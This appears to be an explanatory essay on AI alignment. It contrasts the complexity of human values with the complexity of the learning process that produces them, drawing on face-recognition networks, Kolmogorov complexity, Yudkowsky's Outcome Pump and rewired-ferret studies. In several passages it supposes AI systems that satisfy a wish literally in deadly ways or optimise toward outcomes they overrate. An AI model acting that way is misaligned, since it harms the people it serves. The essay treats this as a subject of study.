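# Complexity of what humans value versus complexity of the process that produces it

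## Two claims about complexity, and how to tell them apart

AI alignment is the effort to build artificial intelligence systems that act in keeping with what people value. Two claims about complexity recur in debates about how hard this will be. The content claim is that human values need a long description and can't be reduced to a few simple rules. The process claim is that the mechanism by which people come to have those values is complicated and hard to reproduce in anything that isn't a human being.

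The two claims sound alike and are easy to confuse. The content claim is about the complexity of what humans value, while the process claim is about the complexity of the process that produces it. A simple process can produce a complicated result.

Face recognition is a case where this happens. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, and nobody can write down the rule by which they do it. Computers learn the skill all the same, with a neural network, which is a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The strengths start out random. The network receives a photograph of one of, say, a hundred people and guesses which of them it shows. A label supplies the right answer, and a number L measures how far off the guess was. The training program then changes every connection strength w by the same rule:

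w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Each update checks whether a slightly larger w would have made the error bigger or smaller, then moves w a small step (η sets the size) in the direction that shrinks the error. The process then repeats with the next photograph. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton (2021), in *Deep Learning for AI*, call this approach "conceptually simple" and find it very surprising that it works so well with large amounts of data and computing power.

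The trained network is complex. A network of a common design has more than a hundred million connection strengths, and whatever rule it uses for telling faces apart is spread across them. *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization* (Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel, 2026) trained 1,224 such networks. They all had the same layout and learning rule, and differed only in their training photographs, which showed between 2 and 1,000 people, all White adults, with between 1 and 300 pictures of each. Each network then judged whether two new photographs showed the same person. The score is the chance that a network rates a random pair of pictures of one person as more alike than a random pair of pictures of two people, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

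Networks trained on fewer than ten photographs did about equally well on White and Asian faces (the gap was 0.016, which could easily be noise), but the gap was 0.175 for networks trained on tens of thousands. Turning a White face upside down barely lowered the performance of the least experienced networks, but lowered that of the most experienced ones by 0.18. Both effects came from the photographs, since the learning rule contains nothing about race or which way up a face should be.

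These results are about networks, and Guy and colleagues caution that children don't learn faces from labelled batches of photographs and may be born with predispositions that the networks lack. But the networks are enough to separate the two claims, because their learning rule can be written in one line, while nobody could write out by hand what they learned.

Process and content can each be simple or complex, which gives four combinations. A thermostat is simple on both counts. Someone turns a dial to 20 degrees, and the content is a single rule to heat below that temperature and stop above it. The face recogniser has a simple process and complex content, provided "process" means only the learning rule and not the photographs. In the reverse case, two states could bargain over a border river for eight years, through changes of government, a drought and a walkout, and agree on a one-line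 treaty clause that lets each side draw half the water. A tax code is complex on both counts. Decades of elections, lobbying and court rulings went into it, and it contains thousands of pages of exceptions that follow from no general principle.

The river clause and the face recogniser call for opposite approaches from anyone who wants to reproduce them. Anybody can copy the clause in ten seconds, so two other states that like the rule needn't repeat the eight-year process that produced it. Writing out the content of the face recogniser is impractical, but anyone who has the photographs and the learning rule can train a new one, or they can copy the file, though it is long. Human values resemble the face recogniser if the content claim is true of them and the process claim is false, and they resemble the tax code if both claims are true.

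### What "complex" means

The content claim can be stated precisely using Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x. A string of a million sevens has a tiny K, because a program of about twenty characters prints it. For a record of a million coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the record itself, so K is about a million bits. This is because there are far more possible records than short programs, and fewer than one record in half a million has a program even twenty bits shorter than the record. The first million digits of pi look as patternless as coin tosses, but their K is small because a program of a few lines prints them.

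Changing the programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount that doesn't depend on the object. No program can compute K in general. A short program for an object shows that the object is simple, but it is impossible to prove that a particular object's K exceeds a certain threshold. So nobody should expect a proof of the content claim. Its defenders have to argue from the failure of the short descriptions tried so far and from general reasons why others would fail too.

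K measures only the length of a description, not importance or difficulty. The results of a million coin tosses have an enormous K, but nobody cares about them. A safe's combination is only a few digits long but can take a burglar all night to find, while a phone book is long but easy to photocopy. Computer scientists use a separate measure, called logical depth, for running time.

Running time matters for the exact wording of the content claim. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, from an online forum where much of this debate took place, says that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity. (The object x here would be something like a function that takes in a possible outcome and returns how good it is.) Arbital's *Complexity of value*, from an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, notes that there may be a very short program that re-runs whole evolutionary histories, creates and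 discards a hundred billion intelligent species, and picks out one that ended up much like humanity. If so, K of human values is small, but the program would need an absurd amount of computation and would do terrible things to the species it simulated.

For this reason, Arbital's claim applies only to methods of building AI that are workable and morally acceptable. It says that, given such methods, no one could reliably know of a brief way to write down an AI's goals that would lead the AI to achieve enough of what is valuable. The claim also covers only goals that are complete when the programmer finishes writing them, so it doesn't apply to an AI that keeps learning from people what they want. This is narrower than the claim that "human values are complicated", and much confusion comes from forgetting how much narrower it is.

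The process claim has no equally standard formal version. One could measure the complexity of the process as the length of the shortest program that carries out the mechanism by which people acquire values. That would capture how complicated the mechanism is, but not how hard it is to reproduce. A short mechanism might be hard to discover, like the combination of the safe, and a long one might be easy to copy for someone who had the full specification.

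### The parts of the process

"The process by which people acquire values" includes at least four things. The learning procedure is the general rule by which a brain or a network changes with experience, as distinct from what it learns. Innate drives are the genetically specified signals of reward and aversion that train the rest of the brain, such as pain, a sweet taste and perhaps the company of other people. Experience is everything a person sees, does and hears from others, including their culture. Chance is what remains, the accidents of wiring and timing that make identical twins from one household turn out somewhat different.

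The face networks have a counterpart for each. The update rule is the learning procedure, and the photographs are the experience. Chance enters through the random starting strengths and through which photographs happen to be in the set. Because the particular pictures could sway the result in small sets, Guy and colleagues trained thirty separate networks for every combination with a hundred people or fewer. The nearest thing to an innate drive is L, the measure of error, because it defines what counts as doing well. Changing it changes what a network learns. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks optimized for face and object recognition*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on different mixtures of tasks, such as identifying faces or sorting objects into categories. The mixture affected how the networks came to represent face-like objects, such as a house whose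 windows look like eyes.

The parts are harder to separate in people. In studies that Guy and colleagues review, people of Asian descent whom European parents had adopted at a young age recognised White faces as well as Asian ones, or better, which suggests that experience shapes face recognition. A further study suggests that contact with another group after the age of twelve no longer closes the gap in recognition. If so, the human learning procedure changes with age, which makes it less simple than a fixed rule. Shortly after birth, infants already prefer to look at upright faces. This preference is probably closest to a drive, since it affects what the infant looks at and therefore learns from, but it could also be counted as a small piece of ready-made knowledge.

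One part of the process can be simple while another is complex. Suppose the brain's learning procedure would fit on a page, but the full list of innate drives would take a thousand pages. Two people could then agree on every fact and still disagree about whether human values come from a simple process. Experience is never simple. The largest training sets contained 300,000 photographs, and a childhood contains far more than that. Someone who calls the process simple nearly always means the learning procedure, sometimes together with the drives, so it helps to check which they mean.

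### Alignment, specification and preference

Four more terms come up throughout the debate, and the first is alignment. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, broadly describes it as the challenge of making sure that autonomous artificial agents act in ways that fit with humans and their values once they are at work in society. This definition concerns how the agents behave. It doesn't require them to acquire their values as people do, or even to have human values, if some other arrangement would make them behave well.

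Value specification is the narrower task of producing an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones as people would judge them. A programmer might try to write the function by hand or train a network on examples of people's judgements, much as one trains a network to recognise faces. The content claim is mainly a reason to think that writing the function by hand will fail.

Fragility of value is the claim that a description of human values with a small part missing or wrong can lead to outcomes with little or no value. LessWrong Wiki compares this to dialing a phone number, where getting nine of ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend. A long description can survive a lot of damage, as a novel with a page torn out is still mostly the same novel, so the claim that human values need a long description doesn't by itself show that a small omission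 would be disastrous.

What a system believes also differs from what it prefers. Its beliefs are its picture of how things are, including what people want, and its preferences are what it acts to bring about. The standard illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only aim is to maximise the number of paperclips. According to LessWrong Wiki, such a machine need not disagree with anybody about morality, just as a person need not disagree with the machine about which action would yield the most paperclips. Each could answer the other's question correctly without being motivated by the answer. A system could therefore have a full and accurate description of human values, however long, among its beliefs and none of those values among its preferences.

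The distinction affects what one can infer from either claim. A pessimist may reason that because human values are complicated, an AI that shared them would need a complicated upbringing, which makes alignment hard. An optimist may reason that because the brain learns by a simple rule, anything that learns by a similar rule will acquire values easily, which makes alignment easy. Both arguments need extra premises to get from a claim about one thing to a conclusion about another. The question is therefore how much harder or easier one should expect alignment to be if one knew only that human values need a long description, or only that the process behind them is complicated (or simple).

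## The claim that human values need a long description

### The Outcome Pump

The best-known argument for the content claim is a thought experiment in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), one of the essays that started this debate. The Outcome Pump is an imaginary, mindless device that grants wishes using a time machine. The user specifies an outcome, and the device resets time repeatedly until that outcome occurs. If the user asks for heads and tosses a coin, the only toss anyone experiences comes up heads.

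The user can also give each outcome its own chance of triggering a reset, a setting that Yudkowsky calls the future function. Let p(o) be the ordinary probability of an outcome o, and r(o) the chance of a reset if o happens. The chance that the user ends up living in o is then

P(o) ∝ p(o) · (1 − r(o))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". For a fair coin, a reset chance of 99% on heads and 1% on tails gives odds of 99 to 1 in favour of tails. An outcome's chances depend on how likely it was to begin with and how it scores on the future function, and nothing else about it counts.

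In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building while his mother is trapped inside. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so he holds up a photograph for its scanners to find her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the sky, which scores very well because it takes her far from the centre. The pump also has a button for users who regret their wish, but every future function makes it extremely unlikely that anyone will press it. A burning beam falls on the user before he can reach the button.

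Suppose the user had added a condition that the building mustn't explode. Then his mother falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky drafts a longer wish that also forbids the walls to crumble, since she would then no longer be inside a building, and forbids waiting until the fire is out and a worker can carry away her body. Each condition rules out only one bad way of getting her out. The user doesn't foresee the others because a human rescuer would never consider them, so "get my mother out" sounds much safer than it is.

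A man who asks a machine to get his mother out of a burning building forbids it to do so by blowing up the gas main, because he can foresee that the explosion would kill her. He works this out from what he cares about and what he expects to happen, not from a stored rule about gas mains. Yudkowsky compares entering such verdicts into the machine one at a time to teaching a computer arithmetic by entering every sum separately.

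The comparison can also support the opposite view, because the rule for addition is short even though there are endlessly many sums. Likewise, a long list of forbidden events doesn't show that the values behind it are complicated. The four-word wish "keep my mother alive" would have ruled out the explosion, the fall and the wait for the body.

The better evidence for the content claim comes later in the essay, where Yudkowsky varies what the user might care about when saving their mother. Surviving with bad burns is worse than surviving unhurt. Being dragged out by a giant purple monster that leaves her traumatised is worse than being rescued by a firefighter, but better than dying. A wormhole to a desert island would keep her healthy but cut her off from everyone she knows. The user would let the family dog die to save her, but not a stranger. Yudkowsky also asks whether they would let a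 convicted murderer die, and whether it matters if she has a terminal illness and eighteen months to live. "Keep my mother alive" doesn't specify any of these judgements, and few of them seem to follow from one another. Yudkowsky concludes that a person's judgements have a finite but large Kolmogorov complexity, and that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

How much of a morality the wish must include depends on how much the machine can do. A device that could only unlock one of the building's three doors would need almost none to be safe. Yudkowsky allows for this by excluding wish-granters without much power or intelligence. As a machine gains more ways to reach a goal, more of them will affect something the user cares about, and the user can't predict what.

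Yudkowsky added a preface in May 2024 to say that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values and was never about what an AI could understand or predict. Whether language models refute it anyway is a separate dispute. He loosely bounds the length of the description between a hundred and a billion bits, with 13,333 as an illustrative figure, and thinks the problem is roughly the same anywhere in that range. These bits have to get into the system's preferences, but the essay makes no claim about how hard it is to put them there. Its claim is consistent with people doing so by entering 13,333 yes-or-no answers.

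These figures are guesses, and they are smaller than the word "complex" suggests. 13,333 bits is 1,667 bytes, or about a page of printed text. A billion bits is 125 megabytes, less than the usual file size of a face recogniser with a hundred million connection strengths. On this estimate, a description of human values would be longer than "maximise happiness" but shorter than many of the files people store on a phone.

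### Frankena's list and the missing core

Arbital breaks the case into propositions called intrinsic complexity, incompressibility and fragility. Together they would imply that no simple hand-coded goal gets an AI to achieve an adequate share of what is valuable, whether "adequate" means 90% or 20%.

Intrinsic complexity means that what people want an AI to achieve involves many independent facts, which no single simple rule generates. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes to fill the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction, it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a human in a perfect simulation. The programmer objects that relationships should be real, and the AI asks what makes a relationship good. Each answer contains something the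 AI couldn't have derived from the earlier ones.

An invented dialogue can't establish that the facts are independent. For outside evidence, Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures and people seem to value for their own sake. It includes life, consciousness, health, pleasure, truth, knowledge, beauty, love, friendship, cooperation, just distribution, self-expression, freedom, peace, adventure, novelty and a good reputation, along with a dozen or so others.

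The natural response is that some items are only means to others, as when people value freedom because free people are happier. Arbital's test is to ask what an agent that cared only about happiness would do if it had much more power. An agent with little influence might well promote freedom, because a bit more freedom makes people a bit happier. A very powerful one would stop promoting freedom because it would have better options, such as making a vast number of brains and setting each to maximum happiness. Someone who thinks this outcome lacks something must value freedom, or something else on the list, for more than the happiness it brings.

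The test is a good one, but it doesn't show that the description must be long. Frankena's list fits in a paragraph. If human values need thousands of bits, most of those bits must go into defining the individual terms, and Arbital says that many of the terms probably have no simple definition that separates their valuable forms from their worthless ones. A reader who has had friends understands the word "friendship", but a program that starts with nothing would need a description of how friendship differs from flattery, a business contact, and a hallucinated companion.

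Arbital contrasts all this with finding out what is true, which it takes to have a simple core. An ideal reasoner prefers simpler hypotheses, and prefers hypotheses that match the evidence. Both preferences fit in one line:

P(h | e) ∝ 2^(−K(h)) · P(e | h)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and K(h) is the hypothesis's Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit of K(h) halves the hypothesis's starting probability. Natural selection shaped people to answer questions such as where to find fruit and who is plotting against them. In doing so, it gave them enough of this core for their descendants to work out general relativity, which no hunter-gatherer needed.

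If values have no such core, an AI trained to act well in situations A, B and C may act badly in a very different situation D, because D depends on some fact about human values that never came up before. An AI's skill at physics carries over more reliably to new physics problems.

One could object that the contrast compares an ideal theory of knowledge with the messy practice of ethics. Nobody can compute the formula above, and real scientists rely on many habits and tricks. Ethics also has one-line ideals, such as "maximise total wellbeing". But the formula for truth has no term that depends on what humans are like, while defining "wellbeing" raises most of the same questions as Frankena's list. Mistakes about facts also have consequences that help correct them, such as the crash of a rocket built on a wrong theory, whereas an AI with a wrong theory of friendship gets no comparable correction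 unless people object.

The claim does not cover what Arbital calls "meta" solutions, which specify the goal indirectly. Examples are an AI that learns values from labelled examples and asks about unclear cases, one that models what its user means and does that, and "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. "Find out what these people want and do it" is a short instruction. An AI that followed it would still end up with a long description of human values, but the information would come from the people, so the programmer would not have to write it down. The program could therefore be short however complicated human values are. Arbital adds that nobody yet knows a simple rule that would take in observations of people and reliably return their true values.

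A commenter on the Arbital page doubts that the length of the description matters much if values can be specified indirectly. He says the practical choice is whether to commit irrevocably to some formula now, which would be rash even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds. The reply is that small tasks need values too. If there were a simple, reliable way to tell an AI to paint all the cars pink without filling the galaxies with pink cars, much of the problem would go away, even if humanity's long-term future were still undecided.

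### Does the list compress?

Incompressibility is the proposition that the long list of things humans value has no short explanation, and that no simple instruction will happen to produce outcomes of high value either. Arbital cites failed attempts to reduce all value to one thing, such as pleasure (Jeremy Bentham) or the compression of sensory information (the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber). People keep making new proposals, so refuting them one at a time would never settle the matter. Arbital relies instead on the fact that most strings, like most records of coin tosses, can't be compressed.

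The fact is easy to check. A 1,000-byte string has 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 such strings. To shorten one by 10 bytes (80 bits), there must be a program of at most 7,920 bits that prints it. The number of programs that short is at most

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^7920 = 2^7921 − 1

and each of them prints at most one string. The share of 1,000-byte strings that anyone could shorten by 10 bytes is therefore less than

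2^7921 / 2^8000 = 1 / 2^79

or about one in 600 billion trillion. Arbital gives the figure as fewer than 1 in 1,024, which is true but a huge understatement. 1,024 is 2^10, so it looks as though somebody counted ten bits where the text has ten bytes. To squeeze a string down to 10 bytes in total, which is closer to what a one-line theory of value would have to do, the share is below 1 in 2^7919.

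The count assumes that the string was drawn at random, with every string equally likely, but human values did not arise that way. Most strings that people care about are far from random. An ordinary zip program cuts an English novel to less than half its size. Several centuries of recorded planetary positions fill a long table of numbers, but they follow quite closely from the law of gravity and the planets' positions and speeds on one day. An astronomer would have been wrong to argue from the count that no such law could exist.

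Defenders of the claim can say that human values are more like the random string than like the planets, because nobody designed the brain around one goal and every part of it has accidental detail. They can add that simple value systems are a tiny minority of all possible ones, so we should need strong evidence to believe that people have one. But this second argument works only if all value systems start out equally likely, and the formula for ideal reasoning gives simple hypotheses a higher starting probability. That doesn't help a hypothesis that doesn't fit the evidence, though, and "people value only pleasure" fits badly with what people say and do.

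The counting argument depends on whether the items on the list are independent. If human values contain 5,000 separate facts, each of which could have gone either way, the count applies, because nearly all of the 2^5000 possible combinations take about 5,000 bits to write down. Without independence, the count shows nothing about human values. The argument adds little to the case for intrinsic complexity, and the failures of Bentham and his successors are better evidence for it.

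### Could people's values be simple after all?

Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to LessWrong, has asked what would be wrong with simple values. He grants that people's behaviour and emotions are complicated. Yudkowsky's essay "Thou Art Godshatter" may be right about how evolution gave people so many separate motives. But a motive isn't necessarily a value. If a person's real values are those they would endorse after thinking everything through, much of the complexity might be habit they would discard.

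Another contributor asked Dai whether he would really discard boredom, which Yudkowsky considers an important value. Dai feels boredom and sometimes wishes he felt it less. The only reason he can find to keep it in an ideal future is that he dislikes things that are too easy, and he suspects this dislike comes mostly from wanting to be seen as someone who enjoys a challenge. He doesn't want to base a future on that. He can't see why he must keep boredom, but he isn't certain he would give it up.

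Arbital acknowledges the weakness this objection targets, which is that nobody can establish the thesis for certain without first settling on an account of what makes something valuable. One such account is reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's principles and particular judgements no longer conflict after mutual revision. The page predicts that the complexity will survive this revision, but Dai sees no argument that it has to.

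There are reasons to expect the complexity of human values to survive reflection. Most people say they wouldn't give up sympathy or variety, and valuing something gives a person a reason to keep valuing it, as when someone who loves novelty wants to go on loving it. This is decent evidence about what people would choose, but not that they would be right, since people have the same kind of reason to keep their dogmas. The result may also depend on where someone starts. A person who already feels that morality ought to be simple could arrive at a simple theory, while a neighbour who dislikes oversimplification could arrive at a complicated one. In that case, human values wouldn't have a single description length.

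Another reply is that the supposedly simple theories aren't that simple. Utilitarianism, for example, is the view that one should bring about the greatest total of wellbeing. Before anyone could program it, they would have to decide whether to count the total or the average, whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, how to compare infinite worlds, and which physical systems feel anything at all. They would also have to decide whether a program that stores its pleasure as a number is happier when the number is bigger. Utilitarians have argued about these questions for decades without producing a version that a programmer could implement. Dai answers that few of them had reason to try until recently.

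Dai thinks that people might drop the items other than happiness from Frankena's list. A hedonist, who holds that only happiness matters, can go further and say that people were mistaken to include them. A consistent hedonist would call a universe of brains at maximum happiness the best possible outcome, and would dismiss the reader's unease as a prejudice formed in a world where happy people also had friends and freedom. Arbital's test relies on that unease, so it can't persuade such a hedonist.

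If hedonism is true, the content claim is hard to defend as a claim about what is good. A definition of happiness might need many bits, but surely fewer than a definition of happiness together with everything else on the list. The content claim is much easier to defend as a claim about what people value, since most people aren't hedonists and wouldn't choose the universe of happy brains. What people value is what matters for alignment, because a builder who hard-coded happiness would be risking everyone's future on a disputed theory.

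It is easier to avoid the bet than to settle the dispute. Even if some simple theory is correct, nobody knows which one, and someone unsure among twenty theories can't express their position with just one of them. Dai's point still matters for long-run plans, because if values might be simple, someone could reasonably hope to find the formula within a few decades and program it in directly, whereas if they are certainly complicated, nobody should spend time looking for it.

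### Missing parts and small errors

Arbital's last proposition, fragility, is that a slightly wrong description can lose all of the value. If an exact specification of worthwhile happiness takes 1,000 bytes, an AI that has only 950 of them might achieve 0% of the value rather than the hoped-for 95%. Arbital's example is an AI that understands everything about a life well lived except that somebody has to be there to experience it.

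Yudkowsky had made this claim earlier, in *Value is Fragile* (2009). He describes three minds that each have nearly all of human value. The first lacks boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience until the end of time. The second cares about the feelings people enjoy but not about what those feelings refer to, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without ever doing either. The third doesn't value subjective experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He claims that more than one omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be. *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), also by Yudkowsky, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the values whose loss would do the most harm.

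How much an omission matters depends on how the parts of value combine. If twenty goods each contributed a twentieth of the total regardless of the others, an AI that ignored one would lose at most 5%. Bach's fugues are probably like that, since a world without them could still be very good. Consciousness is different because the other goods seem to need it. It acts more like a factor in a multiplication, so leaving it out would reduce the total to zero.

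In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival, Katja Grace (2022) objects that these examples all set some component of value to zero, so they are little evidence about smaller errors. The same reasoning would make human faces fragile, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet networks that learn to generate faces don't leave out the nose. Almost none of the pictures on a website of computer-generated faces looked anatomically odd to Grace. An adult who writes down human values from memory may leave out boredom, much as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose. She guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, and that people kept the conclusion that values are fragile after the method changed.

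A toy calculation shows how much the kind of error in an AI's objective can matter. Suppose that a future contains amounts a and b of two goods, discovery and friendship, which compete for the same resources, so that a + b = 1. Let the true value be √(a·b), so that neither good is worth anything without the other. The best split is half and half. An AI whose objective omits friendship puts everything into discovery and achieves nothing of value. An AI whose objective includes both but gives discovery slightly too much weight, maximising a^0.55 · b^0.45, splits the resources 55 to 45 and gets 99.5% of the best possible value.

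Grace adds that people's values differ from one another, probably even after long reflection. If an AI's errors kept its values within the range of human variation, the future it produced would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other person. She says she can't describe a utility function that would be disastrous yet close enough to a human one to result from extensive training. The danger therefore depends on how large the errors are and how large they can safely be, and nobody has measured either.

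Small errors are safe if they are small everywhere. Suppose an AI's score for every outcome is within ε of the true value. It may overrate the outcome it picks by up to ε and underrate the best outcome by up to ε, so its choice falls short of the best by at most 2ε. But this requires the scores to be accurate even for outcomes unlike anything in the training data, and an AI that searches for the highest score will tend to pick whatever it overrates most.

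Face networks behave differently depending on how people use them. A network that generates typical faces produces good ones. Searching for the picture that a network that judges images scores highest usually yields one full of noise and strange repeated patterns, which no person would pick as the best example of anything. Grace's comparison works for an AI that acts as its training examples did, but it is much weaker for one that looks for the most extreme outcome its idea of value allows. Someone who expects future systems to be of the first kind can accept all of Yudkowsky's examples without being very worried by them.

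How fragile a description of values is therefore depends on how it is used. The same 950 bytes do the most damage in a system that optimises hard, has great power, and can't be corrected. They do much less in one that makes modest changes and lets people adjust its goals when they dislike the results. Arbital similarly concludes that if values are complex and fragile, an AI will need some way to recover from errors, and must be willing to let people change its preferences.

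A learned description can also be missing a part entirely. Arbital points out that labelled examples teach an AI only the distinctions that make a difference somewhere in the data. A network trained on photographs of faces learns about noses because every photograph shows one, but no photograph or transcript shows consciousness. Every person in the data who laughed with a friend was presumably conscious, so the examples fit "people should be happy" and "things should behave as happy people do" equally well, and adding more examples of the same kind would not change that.

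## Is the brain's learning procedure simple or specialised?

People acquire their values through their brains, and researchers disagree about how much of the brain's know-how is present before learning starts. If nearly all of it comes from one general learning rule, an engineer could hope to write that rule down, as with the face recogniser. If the brain instead has hundreds of separate learning mechanisms, each with its own rule and built-in assumptions, copying the process would be much more work.

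### Two accounts of what is innate

Evolved modularity is the view that the mind consists largely of innate mechanisms, each specialised for one problem our ancestors faced. Its best-known defenders, the psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby, compare the mind to the body, where the heart pumps blood, the liver removes poisons, and neither could do the other's work. Similarly, Cosmides and Tooby (1993) suggest in *Evolutionary Psychology* that a woman who chose a mate with the circuits she uses to choose food might pick a huge chocolate bar.

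A mechanism made for one problem can contain useful assumptions about it, which Cosmides and Tooby call a crib sheet. It is useful to assume that a person reaching for a cup wants something, but it is a mistake to assume the same of a falling stone. A mind therefore needs separate crib sheets for people and objects, and a rule of inference that works on every subject can't contain either. Their list of innate circuits includes ones for faces, solid objects, cause and effect, other people's intentions, the meanings of words, and choosing food and mates. They accept that people learn, but they think different mechanisms do the learning in different areas, so a child learns grammar in a different way from a fear of snakes.

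*Evolutionary psychology and the brain*, by Duchaine, Cosmides and Tooby, quotes the psychologist C. R. Gallistel, who compares believing in a general-purpose learning process to believing in a general-purpose sense organ, which nobody has. But eyes and ears have to differ because light and sound are physically different. Both reach the brain as trains of nerve impulses, so one learning procedure might be able to handle either.

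According to the universal learning hypothesis, people learn nearly all mental abilities through one general procedure, starting from a small innate base. Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, set it out in 2015 in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. His innate base includes the learning and reward machinery, which he calls "somewhat complicated", a rough initial architecture that determines which brain areas connect to which, and a small library of simple circuits, which he compares to a computer's operating system. He thinks people learn everything else, including how to recognise faces, plan and use language. He estimates that 99.999% of an adult mind is learned, but this can only be a guess, since nobody has measured the information in a mind.

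The two accounts differ less than their names suggest. In a later review, also called *Evolutionary Psychology* (2013), Cosmides and Tooby accept that some of the mind's mechanisms are fairly general. But they argue that a learner whose only built-in content is a few rewards, such as food, water and sex, couldn't produce behaviour that reliably served reproduction. Cannell's learner starts with more than that. He describes the main disagreement as being over how much specialised know-how comes from the genome and how much from a lifetime of general-purpose learning.

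Much of Cannell's case rests on the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, which handles most of seeing, hearing, planning and speaking. The cortex has a similar layered structure throughout, a discovery he credits to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. The genome is also too small to list the brain's connections one by one. It has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 6 billion bits, while a brain has about 100 trillion connections, or roughly 17,000 for every bit. Cannell concludes that the genome lays out whole areas and fills each by repeating a simple pattern.

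This argument rules out a complete wiring list in the genome, but a short set of growth rules can still produce something quite specialised. The genome doesn't list the cells of the hand either, yet hands develop thumbs. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, a review of how senses develop, describes the cortex as starting out as an undifferentiated sheet with common features throughout. Genetically controlled chemical gradients then mark out its regions, and neural activity partly directs the finer structures inside each one. Experimenters have to change that activity to find out how much it contributes.

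### Rewired ferrets and human echolocation

In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers operated on ferrets within a day or so of birth. They removed some of the places where nerve fibres from the eye normally end and cut off the usual input to the auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed their signals on to the auditory cortex.

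Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, later showed four of these ferrets striped patterns at various angles and recorded which parts of the auditory cortex responded. In a normal visual cortex, each cell responds best to lines at one angle, and cells that prefer similar angles sit together. The rewired auditory cortex developed both features. Its cells were tuned as sharply as those in normal visual cortex, but their arrangement was less orderly. "Pinwheels", points around which cells preferring different angles are arranged like spokes, were a quarter as dense as in three normal ferrets. Sur told MIT News that the new networks remained different from those of the visual cortex.

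The same laboratory tested whether the animals could use this cortex to see. It trained ferrets rewired on one side to respond in one way to light and in another to sound. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets gave the response for light. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex badly damaged their ability to detect that light, but not their hearing.

Cannell considers such results decisive against evolved modularity, at least for the cortex. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept the results but dispute the interpretation. They think the visual and auditory areas already perform similar basic operations on whatever signals arrive, so the rewired area may have performed its usual operations on unusual input. The animals only had to notice a light, which doesn't require the newly formed map of angles. But rewired ferrets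 could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal sight, so the pathway supports more than detecting light.

The objection supports part of Cannell's claim, because if the areas for sight and sound are similar enough to process each other's signals, much of the sensory cortex is built to a shared plan. Makin and Krakauer deny the further claim that any area can learn any job. They point out that nobody knows what would have happened if the surgeons had sent the visual signals to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different structure. A shared circuit might also be innate rather than the product of a shared learning rule.

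Cannell's other main evidence comes from blind people who find their way by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes. Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011), in *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, studied two blind men who could do this well enough to hike and ride mountain bikes. One had lost his eyes at 13 months, and the other had lost his sight at age 14. The researchers put microphones in the men's ears and recorded their clicks and the echoes outdoors in front of a tree, a car and a lamp post. They also made matching recordings without the echoes, then played both sets to the men while scanning their brains.

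The two sets of recordings differed only in very faint echoes. Those echoes increased activity in the primary visual cortex of both blind echolocators, more strongly in the man who went blind as a baby, and made no measurable difference in the auditory cortex. Two sighted men who heard the same recordings showed no difference anywhere in the brain. The sighted men also couldn't echolocate, so the comparison can't separate the effects of blindness from those of echolocation. The larger problem is that a scan shows where activity happens, but not whether the person needs that activity to perform the task.

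Later studies found echo-related activity in the same part of the brain, but they tested few people. *Neural substrates of spatial processing and navigation in blindness*, which pools brain-imaging results, lists one study with five blind participants and another with six. Expert echolocators are rare, and *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Evidence Accumulation in Human Click-Based Echolocation* (García-Lázaro and Teng, 2026) still included only four.

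Researchers can get round the shortage by training beginners. For *Changes in primary visual and auditory cortex of blind and sighted adults*, Norman, Hartley and Thaler (2024) taught echolocation to 12 blind and 14 sighted people for ten weeks. With the two groups pooled, the primary visual cortex responded more to echoes after training than before. Norman and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with a cortex divided strictly by sense. It fits better with Makin and Krakauer's view that visual areas may receive weak signals from the other senses in everybody, and that blindness or practice can amplify them. A change within ten weeks in sighted adults looks more like existing connections getting stronger than a new system being built.

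Amplification can have large effects. Meredith and Allman (2012), in *Early Hearing-Impairment Results in Crossmodal Reorganization of Ferret Core Auditory Cortex*, used drugs to damage the hearing of three young ferrets. Once the animals had matured, 72% of the cells recorded in their main auditory areas responded to touch, compared with 1% in ferrets with normal hearing. Whether these cells took on a new function or began to respond to signals that had always reached them, their function clearly depended on experience.

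### Fixed maps, injuries and newborn animals

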